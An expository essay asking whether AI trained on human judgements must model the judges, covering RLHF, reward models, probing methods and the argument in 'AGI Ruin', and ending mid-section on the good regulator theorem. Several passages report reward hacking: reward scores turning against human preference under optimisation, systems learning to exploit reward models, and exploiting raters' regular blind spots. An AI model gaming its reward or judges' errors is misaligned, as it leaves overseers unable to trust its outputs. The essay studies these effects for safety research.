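# Does Imitating Human Judgement Require a Model of Human Minds, and Does It Cap What AI Can Do?

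## Fuzzy judgements and learning by imitation

An AI system can learn what a good summary looks like from human judgements. A person, called the judge, reads an article and a short summary of it, then marks the summary "good" or "bad". Each recorded mark is called a label. After collecting several thousand labels, engineers train the system to predict which label a new summary would get. The system learns from examples of what judges did because nobody has written down a rule for what makes a summary good.

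Developers of chatbots and other language models use arrangements like this for much of what their systems do, and AI safety researchers have asked two questions about the practice. Does a system that predicts such judgements well have to contain some model of the people who make them? And can a system that learned from people become better at the task than those people are?

### Fuzzy tasks

*The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) uses the term "fuzzy tasks" for tasks where no simple algorithmic or hand-coded score is an adequate training signal. Ajeya Cotra's examples include summarising, answering questions, giving advice and writing stories. She contrasts these with the board game Go, whose rules determine who has won, so a computer can score every game and train a program on the results without human judgement. Cotra thinks this signal is enough to train the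 program to play as well as it can, including making moves that top players might not recognise as good.

Existing computed scores for summaries are poor measures of quality. The best known, ROUGE, measures how much wording a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested how often the summary with the higher ROUGE score in a pair was also the one human labellers preferred. When both summaries came from a model trained to copy human ones, this happened about 57 per cent of the time. When both came from a better model, trained on human ratings, it happened about 50 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance.

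*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. On a crisp task, such as proving a theorem, someone can verify success and experts reliably agree. A fuzzy task lacks clear evaluation criteria, and reasonable experts may differ. The paper calls fuzzy tasks "hard-to-supervise" when "human judgement is systematically flawed" on them. Many fuzzy tasks are easier than that. Hardly anyone can specify what makes an image a photograph of a bus, yet people recognise buses without trouble, and the paper counts ordinary writing among the easy cases too. Its main example of a hard-to-supervise task is research. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without good evidence for it.

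The word "systematically" is the most important one here. Random errors tend to cancel once enough judges have voted, but averaging doesn't remove an error that most judges make on the same items. If a fluent summary of a court case reverses who sued whom and most readers miss it, asking a thousand more readers will not correct the mistake.

Marking summaries can fall on either side of the line. Stiennon and colleagues used posts from the discussion site Reddit and summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), which a reader can check against the post in a minute. Even so, the researchers agreed with one another on only 73 per cent of comparisons, and the labellers they had hired and trained agreed with them on 77 per cent. Any fuzzy task will produce some disagreement, and that is not enough to show that the judges were collectively wrong. It would be more worrying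 if they were marking summaries of long technical reports that they had no time to read.

### Learning to predict what people do

Imitation learning means training a system to predict or reproduce what people did or said in a given situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a learner that receives a record of an expert's behaviour, typically pairs of a situation and the action the expert took in it. From these the learner approximates the expert's policy, which is the probability that the expert would take each action in each situation. The usual aim is to replicate the expert, although the survey covers some methods that attempt to do better.

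Predicting labels is also a form of imitation. The situation is an article and its summary, and the action is the mark a judge gives the summary. A system that predicts marks therefore imitates the judge, while one trained to reproduce human-written summaries imitates the writer, who is often a different person with different weaknesses.

Training needs a penalty for bad predictions, and the usual choice is log loss. Write $x$ for the item, $y$ for the label the judge actually gave, and $q(y \mid x)$ for the probability the system had assigned to that label. The penalty is

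$$-\log q(y \mid x).$$

With natural logarithms, a system that gave "good" a probability of 0.9 receives a penalty of about 0.11 if the judge says "good" and 2.30 if the judge says "bad", so confident mistakes add large penalties. Training gradually adjusts the system's internal parameters to reduce the average penalty over all recorded labels.

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, a theoretical paper from 2025, describes copying an expert under log loss as the most widely used algorithm in imitation learning and as an instance of next-token prediction, the method by which language models learn from text. In this method, the "item" is everything written so far and the "label" is the next token. A model trained only this way is a base model. As Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, the loss for a whole text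 is the sum of the penalties at each token, so fitting a language model and fitting a label predictor are the same statistical exercise on different data.

### Why the best predictor copies the mistakes

Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the true share of judges who would give label $y$ to item $x$. Two lines then settle what the ideal predictor does. The expected penalty on the item is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\log q(y \mid x)\right] = -\sum_y p(y \mid x)\,\log q(y \mid x)$$

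$$= H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

*Beliefs Beyond Posteriors* (2026) gives this decomposition in the same form, averaged over items. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable the judges' answers are, and the system cannot lower it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far the prediction is from the judges' actual distribution. It is never negative (because $\log t \le t - 1$, with $t = q/p$), and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are equal. So a system gets the lowest possible penalty by reproducing $p(\text{label} \mid \text{item})$ exactly.

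The derivation makes no reference to truth. Suppose 70 per cent of judges mark the summary that reverses who sued whom as "good" because they miss the reversal. A system that predicts "good" with probability 0.7 receives an average penalty of 0.61. A system that detects the error, and so gives "good" a probability of only 0.05, receives 2.11, more than three times as much, because it mispredicts the judges even though it is right about the summary. Overestimating the majority also raises the penalty, to 1.39 for a prediction of 0.99. Aboulalaâ makes the corresponding point about text, where high probability means "typical, not correct".

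The result describes an ideal that real systems only approach. It assumes that some setting of the parameters can express the judges' distribution, which Aboulalaâ notes is generally false for language models. With enough data, training then moves the model towards the closest distribution it can express, again measured by divergence. Data are also limited, and most summaries receive only one or two marks, far too few to reveal a 70–30 split, so the system has to apply what it learned from similar items.

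Experiments support the practical side of the theory. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) compared fourteen ways of training a model on six text datasets in which several people had labelled the same items, often differently. Two of the simplest methods did best in most cases. One treats each person's label as a separate training example, and the other trains the model directly on the proportions of each label. Both use cross-entropy, which is log loss averaged over the label distribution. The other methods included training on the majority vote, which discards the minority's labels and so trains the model as if everyone had agreed.

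The mathematics constrains what a system predicts, not how it arrives at its predictions. Two systems with identical outputs could differ a good deal internally, including in how much they represent about people.

### Demonstrations, ratings and outcomes

Developers use at least three training signals when they train AI on human data, and these have different consequences for what a system can become. People arguing about imitation often treat them as the same.

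The plainest form of imitation is copying demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues began with 123,169 Reddit posts, each summarized by its author, and trained models to predict the summaries token by token. They saw three drawbacks. Log loss does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as choosing a different synonym. A model lowers its loss by giving probability to every summary in the collection, including careless ones. And when the model writes a summary, it continues from its own words, which can drift from the human text it learned from and make the summary worse.

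Training on ratings takes a detour through a second model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Stiennon and colleagues accordingly showed labellers two summaries of a post and asked which was better, and they collected about 65,000 such comparisons. On these they trained a reward model, which takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. If the labeller preferred summary $y_w$ to summary $y_l$, the penalty was

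$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

This is log loss again. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into a probability that the judge picks $y_w$, so a reward model is trained to imitate judges and outputs a score. The method assumes that preferences depend only on that difference. If judges as a group favoured A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of scores could represent their preferences.

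The next step goes beyond imitation. A model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning, a family of methods for training by trial and reward, shifts the first model towards summaries that score well. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A label predictor is trained to match the judges' 70–30 split, but a model trained against it is pushed towards summaries that nearly all of them would call "good". The method worked well in the 2020 experiment. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to Reddit users' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a model ten times larger that had only copied demonstrations. Longer summaries explained only part of the gain.

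Searching for high scores also finds outputs whose scores are wrong, either because the reward model mispredicts the judges or because the judges are mistaken. Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on pairs in which a person had improved a summary by making it shorter. Human evaluators preferred the improved version 76 per cent of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63 per cent of the time. To limit the damage, they subtracted a penalty when the writer's output moved far from that of the model trained to copy demonstrations. When they weakened the penalty, labellers' opinion of the summaries first rose and then fell, until the reward model's scores were inversely related to human preference. More comparisons or a larger reward model can reduce the first kind of error, but they do not help when the reward model correctly predicts a mistaken judgement. Bowkis and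 colleagues argue that optimising for human approval on hard-to-supervise tasks leaves the errors that people do not notice.

An outcome reward needs no judge because the training score comes from the result itself, such as a won game of Go or a verified proof. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a version for language models. Its experimental system R1-Zero answered mathematics problems in a fixed format so that a program could compare the final answer with the known one, and a compiler ran its code against test cases. No reward depended on the content of its reasoning. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek used no reward models at this stage because it had found that systems learn to exploit them in large training runs.

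Most current language models are trained with some mixture of these methods, as Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The finished DeepSeek-R1 was trained with all three: thousands of worked examples in a conversational style, rule-based rewards for mathematics and code, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety reward model learned from 106,000 responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", which is nearly the same as the summary-marking example with different labels. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer risked teaching the system to game them.

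The judge can also be a language model. The helpfulness model learned from comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a related practice for open-ended tasks, in which developers list explicit criteria for quality, a language model scores the answer on each one, and the combined scores serve as the reward. This reward is still a judgement even though a computer produces it, and training on it depends heavily on how good the judging model is.

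The limits that matter are the writer's when a model learns from demonstrations and the judge's when it learns from ratings. These limits can differ. Cotra observed that the 2020 summariser outdid the Reddit authors it had first copied without really going beyond what the labellers could evaluate. Outcome rewards impose neither limit directly, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by learning from wins and losses alone, but such rewards require a result that a computer can check.

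A predictor that achieves the lowest possible log loss reproduces the judges' verdicts on every item, including the mistaken ones. If it can do so only by modelling the judges, in whatever detail, then it has learned about their blind spots as well as their good sense, and a system trained to get high ratings from it may inherit both. It is less clear whether this caps what the system can do. A system can outdo the people it learned from in several ways, and a model that predicts when judges go wrong might even contain the information needed to correct their mistakes.

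## What counts as an internal model of a human mind

Whether a label predictor has to model its judges depends on what counts as a model. *Thoughts on Human Models*, by the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant, uses the term broadly. It includes models learned from expressions of human values and models that imitate other parts of human thought or behaviour, and one of its examples is an accurate predictor of yes-or-no approval. By that definition, every good label predictor is a human model. The claim that a label predictor must model its judges could be false only if a model has to contain something more specific than good predictions. This section distinguishes four grades of detail.

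### From a rule about length to a simulated reader

The crudest grade is a surface regularity, a link between a visible feature of an item and the mark it gets. Suppose judges call 70 per cent of long summaries "good" and 50 per cent of short ones. If the two lengths are equally common, a predictor that uses the difference has an average log loss of 0.652, against 0.673 for one that always gives "good" a probability of 0.6. This small gain requires no knowledge of why anybody likes long summaries. The regularity holds while new summaries resemble the old ones, but fails when somebody pads a summary with repeated sentences, which lengthen it without making readers like it more. The 2020 reward model that undervalued shortened summaries may have relied partly on a regularity like this.

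A latent variable sums up the judge in a number that nobody recorded and the system has to infer, such as strictness. Let $a_x$ be the general appeal of summary $x$ and $s_j$ the strictness of judge $j$. A simple predictor is then

$$P(\text{good} \mid x, j) = \sigma(a_x - s_j),$$

where $\sigma$ again turns a score into a probability. For a summary with appeal 1, a lenient judge with strictness −1 says "good" 88 per cent of the time and a harsh one with strictness 2 says it 27 per cent of the time. A few marks from a new judge are enough for a rough estimate of $s_j$, which then applies to every later summary. But the formula makes all judges rank the summaries in the same order. If a lawyer prefers the dry, accurate summary and a lay reader prefers the fluent one that reverses who sued whom, no pair of strictness values fits them both.

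A structured psychological model has separate, reusable parts for what the judge believes, what the judge wants from a summary and which mistakes the judge tends to make. In the example of the reversed summary, the landlord sued the tenant, but the system might represent the lay reader as wanting accuracy, tending to skim and therefore believing that the tenant sued the landlord. It would then predict that the reader rates the summary "good". If a note beside the article says who brought the case, only the represented belief has to change for the prediction to become "bad", and the system needs no earlier labels from judges who saw such notes. The same belief also predicts what the reader would answer if asked who sued, whereas a strictness score predicts neither that answer nor the effect of the note.

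Structured models fail when marks do not come from beliefs and aims, as when a tired judge clicks "good" forty times in a row. They are also hard to fit, because one mark is compatible with many combinations of belief and aim. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block recounts an old version of this point, that someone who wants an ice cream cone will grasp one only if he knows it is ice cream. Likewise, a "bad" mark may come from a belief that the summary is wrong or from a dislike of long sentences, and telling which requires marks on other, well-chosen summaries.

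The last grade is a simulation, which runs the steps of a person's thinking. It would work through the article in the order the judge reads it, drop what the judge forgets and reach the mark by the same steps as the judge. It can therefore predict effects that depend on those steps, such as what happens if the judge reads the summary before the article. It also requires the starting state of a particular person and an accurate account of every step, since an early error affects later ones.

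Block describes three such machines, which compute the changes in a person's elementary particles, neurons or psychological mechanisms. The particle version, if anyone could build it, would predict the judge's mark very accurately, but no part of it would represent a belief about a lawsuit. A simulation can therefore predict behaviour in detail without containing a structured psychological model. Block suspected that such machines would do no thinking of their own, though he admitted that his argument was incomplete. Whether or not they think, they would contain the information about the judge.

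### Copying an action and inferring its goal

Cognitive scientists use a behavioural test to tell whether someone has learned a surface regularity or something more structured. The test separates policy imitation, which is copying what another person did, from goal emulation, which is working out what that person wanted and finding one's own way to achieve it. Levy, Roberts-Gaal and Cushman built a fishing game in which the two strategies lead to different choices (*No Evidence for Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Social Learning Strategies*, 2025).

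Players choose between boats, each of which mostly catches one kind of fish and sometimes another. Only one kind is worth points at any time. Players know what each boat tends to catch but not which fish is valuable, and they watch a mentor who does know and always takes the best boat available. In the key sequence, the mentor first picks a boat with a 20 per cent chance of the valuable fish over one with no chance, then a boat with an 80 per cent chance over one with none, then the 20 per cent boat again. The player must now choose between the 20 per cent boat and the 80 per cent boat. A player who copies the mentor's latest choice takes the 20 per cent boat, while one who infers the goal takes the 80 per cent boat, because the mentor chose the 20 per cent boat only when the better one was unavailable.

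The calculation behind goal emulation shows what the extra structure is. The learner values each boat at

$$Q(\text{boat}) = \sum_{\text{fish}} P(\text{fish is valuable} \mid \text{mentor's choices})\; P(\text{fish} \mid \text{boat}),$$

which keeps the mentor's aim separate from the facts about boats. When the available boats change, the learner can recombine the two. Imitation stores only a value for each action.

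People seem to do some of both. A mixture of goal emulation and copying the mentor's last choice best fitted the decisions of 226 participants, and multiplying the rewards by ten did not detectably change the mixture. In simulations that Levy and colleagues ran beforehand, a learner that slowly reinforced the mentor's choices ended up making the same decisions as one that inferred the goal when the valuable fish rarely changed. Emulation clearly beat this kind of imitation only when the valuable fish changed at a moderate rate, about once every five to ten rounds.

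The same should hold for marks on summaries. A judge who keeps rejecting summaries that mention the damages may dislike figures, or may have noticed that the figure is wrong. Both explanations fit the labels equally well until the judge marks a summary with the correct figure. High accuracy on familiar items is therefore weak evidence of which grade of model a system has.

### A table that answers like a person

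Changing the situation does not always settle the matter either, because a system could in principle have the right answer stored for every situation. Block's best-known example is such a machine. Its programmers have listed every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies are all sensible, by asking themselves what, say, Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with what the two parties have typed so far, picks one at random and types its next line. It would converse as well as Aunt Bertha does. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that intelligence therefore depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour.

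Nobody could build the machine. Block considered an estimate that it would need to cover $10^{1500}$ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replied that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a claim about what the word "intelligence" means. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013) estimated the table's size in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Even if the questioner may type only 500 characters at a time, mostly common words, there are about $10^{367}$ possible remarks at each turn. The observable universe has a volume of only about $10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any atomic nucleus. A table for some fifty exchanges would need more than $10^{17{,}500}$ entries.

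McDermott's main objection concerns where the table's entries come from. He sets three ground rules. The table must be complete, since a shorter one with clever tricks would be a different program. Its makers may not fill it by having people act out every conversation, because it would then merely relay those people's thoughts. And it must remain possible that a computer program could model a human mind, leaving conscious experience aside. McDermott then starts with a program that does model Aunt Bertha and runs for at most an hour. It can receive only finitely many inputs, so a series of mechanical rewritings can replace its repeated computations with a vast tree of "if she hears this, she replies that". The result is Block's table. The program's behaviour stays the same throughout, and McDermott finds no step at which it would plausibly have stopped being intelligent.

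The argument makes it harder to dismiss the table as trivial, but it does not show that the finished table still has the parts of the program it came from. If Aunt Bertha had just learned that her sister was ill, a structured model would need one new belief, while a plain table would need new entries for every conversation the news might affect. The table is a human model as this report uses the term, since it contains a great deal of information about a person, though it is still a collection of surface regularities, one for every possible input.

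A system that learns from data cannot reach that limit. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) compares a lookup table to a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and therefore has no answer for 13 × 12. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{225}$ strings of 48 tokens, and no collection of labels could cover more than a tiny fraction of them. Learned systems can do better than exact lookup. Yetman describes Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. When its training data left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98 per cent of the moves it made in a standard test were still legal.

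Some researchers suggest that language models use approximate lookup, which matches a new input to the most similar stored inputs. An approximate English–French table might translate "kitty" as *chaton* because the word shares letter pairs with "kitten". Yetman replies that a table sorted by shared features already represents those features. In a label predictor, those features would usually be surface regularities. The next section covers whether good prediction requires anything more.

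### Mutual information with facts about people

Since behaviour may not reveal the grade, one could measure what is inside the system. Scott Garrabrant has proposed a criterion that needs no list of psychological parts: whether there is mutual information between the system and facts about humans. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For quantities $X$ and $Y$ it is

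$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X \mid Y),$$

where $H$ is again entropy and $H(X \mid Y)$ is what remains of it once $Y$ is known. Suppose half of all judges are strict, so that a judge's type has an entropy of one bit. If some internal state of the system indicates the type correctly 90 per cent of the time for both kinds of judge, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is 0.53 bits. It is zero if the state and the type are independent.

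Kumar and Garrabrant use the idea to explain why an AI system's work may be harder to check when the system models people. If the system designs a city's transport network using knowledge of what people approve of, its output shares more information with the human judgement that is supposed to check it. They also point out that a task can unintentionally carry information about people, since even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer.

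Mutual information is too broad a test for human models, though. For example, a program might check whether summaries are accurate but contain nothing about readers. If half the summaries are accurate, and judges call 90 per cent of the accurate ones and 50 per cent of the others "good", the program's verdict shares about 0.15 bits with the judges' marks, because both depend on whether the summary is accurate.

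Stored data also pass the test. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) shows that, under this definition, a language network's internal representations contain the same amount of information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself. Processing can make information easier to extract but cannot add any. An unread file of labels could therefore have as much mutual information with the judges as a system that had learned to predict their judgements.

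*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) offers a partial remedy. It builds on a measure of usable information, which counts only what a specified kind of predictor can extract, and tests how much of this information a representation provides beyond a baseline. In the paper's study of language, the baseline was the identity of each word. For summaries, it could be whether the summary is accurate. The accuracy checker would then score zero, while a system that also represented readers' habits would score above zero.

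A deeper problem is that mutual information has trouble capturing errors that all judges share, which matter most for a system trained on human judgements. It requires a quantity that varies, as strictness does from judge to judge. A blind spot that every judge has does not vary across judges, so it has zero entropy and its mutual information with anything else is zero. Researchers can still compare items and test whether the system distinguishes the ones that most people get wrong. But they cannot make a similar comparison for what humans in general are like, because nobody can rerun the training in a world where people are different.

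Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, replied to Garrabrant that human modelling is better treated as a scale, say from 0 to 10, than as something a system does or does not do. He thought a system's place on the scale depends mainly on the task and much less on whether people supply the feedback. Predicting which advertisement will persuade someone requires a lot of information about people however the system is trained, while physics requires little even with human graders. Shah allowed that the source of feedback matters more if people judge how the system reached its answer as well as the answer itself. Using made-up figures to illustrate the point, he guessed that this might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, from a low base, and add perhaps 1 per cent for marketing.

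Rating summaries ranks high on Shah's scale because the task is to predict a human reaction. But the scale measures amount, while the four grades describe structure. A system could store surface regularities about millions of judges without modelling their psychology, and a small program could contain a rough but structured model of a single judge.

### Readable information and used information

A system can also carry information about people that doesn't affect what it does. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available at the printing works, though a driver uses only the information about the streets. Yetman therefore counts an internal state as a representation only if the system can exploit the information the state carries, and the state helps cause behaviour that remains reliable when circumstances vary a little.

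The standard way to find readable information in a neural network is a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some property from the network's internal activity. If a probe can tell strict judges from lenient ones using the activity inside a label predictor, strictness is readable there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain why this doesn't show that the network uses it. The probe may have picked up something that merely correlates with strictness, or later stages of the network may ignore the signal. A powerful enough probe can even fit noise, so researchers compare its accuracy with that of a similar probe trained on random labels. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that probes could reliably recover a linguistic property even from models that could not use it for their task.

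To test for use, researchers change the internal activity and watch the output. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced a test by removal. If $h$ is the list of numbers that makes up the network's internal state and $w$ is the direction along which the probe reads strictness, the edited state is

$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$. If the predictions get worse, the network was probably using what the edit removed. The study found that high probe accuracy did not mean that a model relied on the property.

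If the predictions survive the edit, it is also unsafe to conclude that the network doesn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) notes that a removal has to erase the target property completely and leave unrelated information alone. In activation patching, the experimenter instead copies the strictness component from a run with a lenient judge into a run with a harsh one and checks whether the predicted mark rises.

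A model's representations can be readable without being causal, both as they develop and in the finished model. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) calls a quantity causal if edits along the probe's direction change the model's answer more than comparable control edits do. It reports that representations become readable before they become causal. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested Google's model Gemma for a human bias in which people take different risks after a gain or loss depending on whether it has been settled. A probe could read whether the outcome was settled, but edits along that direction did not reliably change the model's bets. The study tested one bias in one model and leaves open how widely the result applies.

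The evidence needed to show that a system uses a model of the judge depends on the grade of model. If the system uses a value for the judge's strictness, replacing it with a lenient judge's value should raise the predicted marks across the board. A structured psychological model has to pass a harder test. Editing the judge's represented belief about who sued whom should change the predicted marks for summaries that mention it, leave predicted complaints about grammar unchanged, and change what the system expects the judge to say when asked who brought the case.

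## The argument that predicting judgements requires modelling the judge

Probes and edits can show what a system contains once someone has built it. Some AI safety researchers think they can predict part of this beforehand. They argue that a system that predicts human judgements well enough will contain a model of the people who make them, whatever its design. The argument has four premises.

1. A label depends on the judge as well as on the item.
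2. The quality of the item does not determine what the judge contributes.
3. A system can therefore reach a low loss on varied items only by tracking the judge's contribution.
4. The most economical way to track it is a structured psychological model, with separate parts for beliefs, aims and typical errors.

If training also favours economical solutions, a good predictor of judgements will end up with a structured psychological model of the judge.

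Much of this argument comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". Random errors only add noise to the labels, but a system can lower its loss by learning regular ones. He concludes that the best predictive explanation of human answers is "a psychological concept", one that correctly predicts the higher scores people give to cases that fool them. He regards this as a fact about the raters that holds whichever system learns from them.

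John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, argues more broadly in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that any model of the real world with enough general predictive power has a model of human values embedded in it, because people are part of the world it has to predict. A simulation of every molecule in a person would contain such a model, though finding the values in it would be hard.

Neither claim establishes the fourth premise. A molecular simulation has no separate part for beliefs, and Yudkowsky says in the same list that an AI system's thoughts are not built from the concepts people use.

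### What a length bias is worth

A small example shows how strongly training rewards a model of the judge. Summaries are good or bad and long or short, and all four combinations are equally common. The judge says "good" with probability 0.9 for good long summaries, 0.6 for good short ones, 0.4 for bad long ones and 0.1 for bad short ones. The judge can tell good from bad but also favours length. The table gives the lowest average log loss, in bits, that a predictor can reach depending on the information it has.

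| What the predictor uses | Average loss per label (bits) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.000 |
| Length only | 0.934 |
| Quality only | 0.811 |
| Quality and length | 0.720 |

A predictor that uses only quality has to average over the two lengths, so it gives "good" a probability of 0.75 for every good summary and 0.25 for every bad one. A predictor that also uses length recovers the judge's actual probabilities. It does better by 0.091 bits per label, and this improvement comes from learning something about the judge, since the long summaries in this example are no better than the short ones. After 110 labels, it will typically have given the judge's labels about a thousand times the probability that the quality-only predictor did.

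It takes very little machinery to collect this reward. Let $q$ be 1 for a good summary and −1 for a bad one, and let $\ell$ be 1 for a long summary and −1 for a short one. Then

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma(1.30\,q + 0.90\,\ell)$$

reproduces all four probabilities. The whole length bias is the coefficient 0.90, which is a surface regularity, the crudest of the four grades of human model. It would be the same number whether the judge takes length as a sign of care or skims long summaries and misses what is wrong with them.

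A structured model of the judge starts to help when circumstances change the judge's bias. Suppose the judge takes length as a sign of care, and some summaries carry a note that software has padded them. If the note makes the judge ignore length, the probabilities for those summaries become 0.75 and 0.25, and a predictor with the fixed coefficient loses an extra 0.103 bits on each of them. But if only one summary in a hundred carries the note, the average extra loss is about 0.001 bits, and a second coefficient that switches off the length bias would remove even that. Representing what the judge believes about length is worthwhile only when many different circumstances affect that belief, so that this one representation replaces a long list of corrections.

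### Whether labels depend on the judge

When people agree on a judgement, a system can sometimes predict it without modelling the judge. If the question is whether a summary gives the right date for a court's decision, all competent judges will answer alike, and the system can predict their answer by checking the date. But questions this clear-cut needed little human judgement in the first place. Judges can also agree because they all make the same mistake, such as missing that a summary has reversed who sued whom. A unanimous label may therefore still depend on how people read, even though it does not vary from judge to judge.

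Scott Garrabrant has raised the possibility that people have access to a core of good reasoning that they cannot write down as code but that is not specific to humans. A system that learned from people how to solve differential equations might then learn this core and very little about people. Garrabrant was unsure whether such a core exists. He and Rohin Shah agreed that even if it does, feedback on a system's reasoning would still carry information about people, because there seems to be no correct way to give that feedback that is independent of humans. The idea is more promising for mathematics than for summaries, because a summary's quality depends partly on what its readers already know and care about.

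The best evidence that labels depend on more than the item comes from a study by Aparna Balagopalan and colleagues, described in Adam Zewe's article for MIT News (*AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, 2023). One group of people answered factual questions, such as whether the dog in a photograph appeared aggressive, without knowing what the answers were for. Another group read a rule, such as a housing ban on aggressive dogs, and said whether each item broke it. The researchers counted each report of an offending feature, such as aggression, as a violation. The two groups' labels then differed by 20 per cent on average for the dogs and by 8 per cent for images that might break a dress code, the largest and smallest gaps in four datasets. People were more likely to report the offending feature than to say that the rule had been broken.

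Large differences remained even when the researchers told the first group more about the setting, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*. This suggests that lack of context does not fully explain the gap. The differences also appeared on the items that people disagreed about most. When the researchers trained models on the factual labels, the models predicted too many violations.

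The photographs were the same for both groups, so what a person is trying to decide must affect the label. This supports the first premise well, but it doesn't show that a predictor needs to model much psychology. The researchers did not test why the gap arises, though Balagopalan suggested that people are generally more lenient when they apply a rule. A predictor could represent that leniency with one number for each kind of question.

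Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that the preferences people express about an AI system's behaviour depend partly on what they believe the system can do. If so, two judges who want the same thing could give opposite labels, and a predictor would need to model their beliefs separately from their goals to account for both labels.

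### Regular errors and the item itself

Yudkowsky's argument requires human errors that recur on the same kinds of item. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between Eli Tyre and Wentworth about that argument, gives everyday examples. If someone spends 95 per cent of a day at a theme park in queues, the queues may make up only 30 per cent of their memory of it. People also expect a long commute to affect their happiness much less than it does. Wentworth gave these figures and findings loosely and from memory, but errors of this kind would be regular enough for a system to learn.

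However, the second premise has a gap, because the item might determine what the judge contributes even though its quality does not. For a fixed group of judges, some share $p(\text{good} \mid x)$ would approve of each summary, and a system can learn that share as it would learn any other property of a text, such as how formal it is. The predictor can thus treat the length bias in the example as a fact about long summaries. The labels distinguish facts about the judge from facts about the item only when the judge or the circumstances change while the item stays the same. An ordinary reward model has no access to such changes, because its input is a post and a summary with no information about who marked it.

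### Shortcuts and noisy labels

The third premise refers to varied items because almost any shortcut can predict judgements well on narrow data. If every long summary in the collection is also a careful one, a predictor can rely on length without losing accuracy. Real reward models have biases of this kind. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026) describes a method of searching for "consistent and undesirable preferences" in them. A language model examines sampled answers and their scores, then describes a possible bias. The researchers measure how strongly the reward model favours the attribute, and another language model suggests variations to test. The search works only for biases that someone can describe briefly, and a single coefficient could represent many of those.

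Defenders of the argument can reply that each shortcut fails on some summaries, so training on a wide enough variety pushes the system towards the real causes of people's marks. This reply holds only for the variety in the training data, because summaries that nobody collected have no effect on training.

Wentworth considers a case in which a base model has already formed a concept of what people want. Engineers then train it on labels so noisy that this concept fits them about as well as a detailed model of the rating process would. The system might then use the concept it already has rather than learn to model its judges. This requires labels good enough to indicate the concept but too poor to reveal how people produced them, and Wentworth allows that no such labels may exist.

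The length example suggests that the range would be narrow. A large bias was detectable after about a hundred labels. If length instead moved the judge's probabilities by only one percentage point either way (0.76 and 0.74 for good summaries), reaching the same strength of evidence would take about 26,000 labels. A large project can collect that many; the 2020 summarisation study collected about 65,000 comparisons. Noise can hide small biases until there are enough labels, but it would have to be severe to hide the biases that matter.

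### The good regulator theorem

Several mathematical results seem able to replace these arguments with a proof. The oldest is in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). A regulator is anything that keeps outcomes steady, such as a cow's nervous system, which regulates the temperature of its blood. Let $S$ be the state of the system, $R$ the regulator's action and $Z = \psi(R, S)$ the outcome they produce together. An optimal regulator minimises the entropy $H(Z)$, so that outcomes vary as little as possible. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the system's state, $R = h(S)$.

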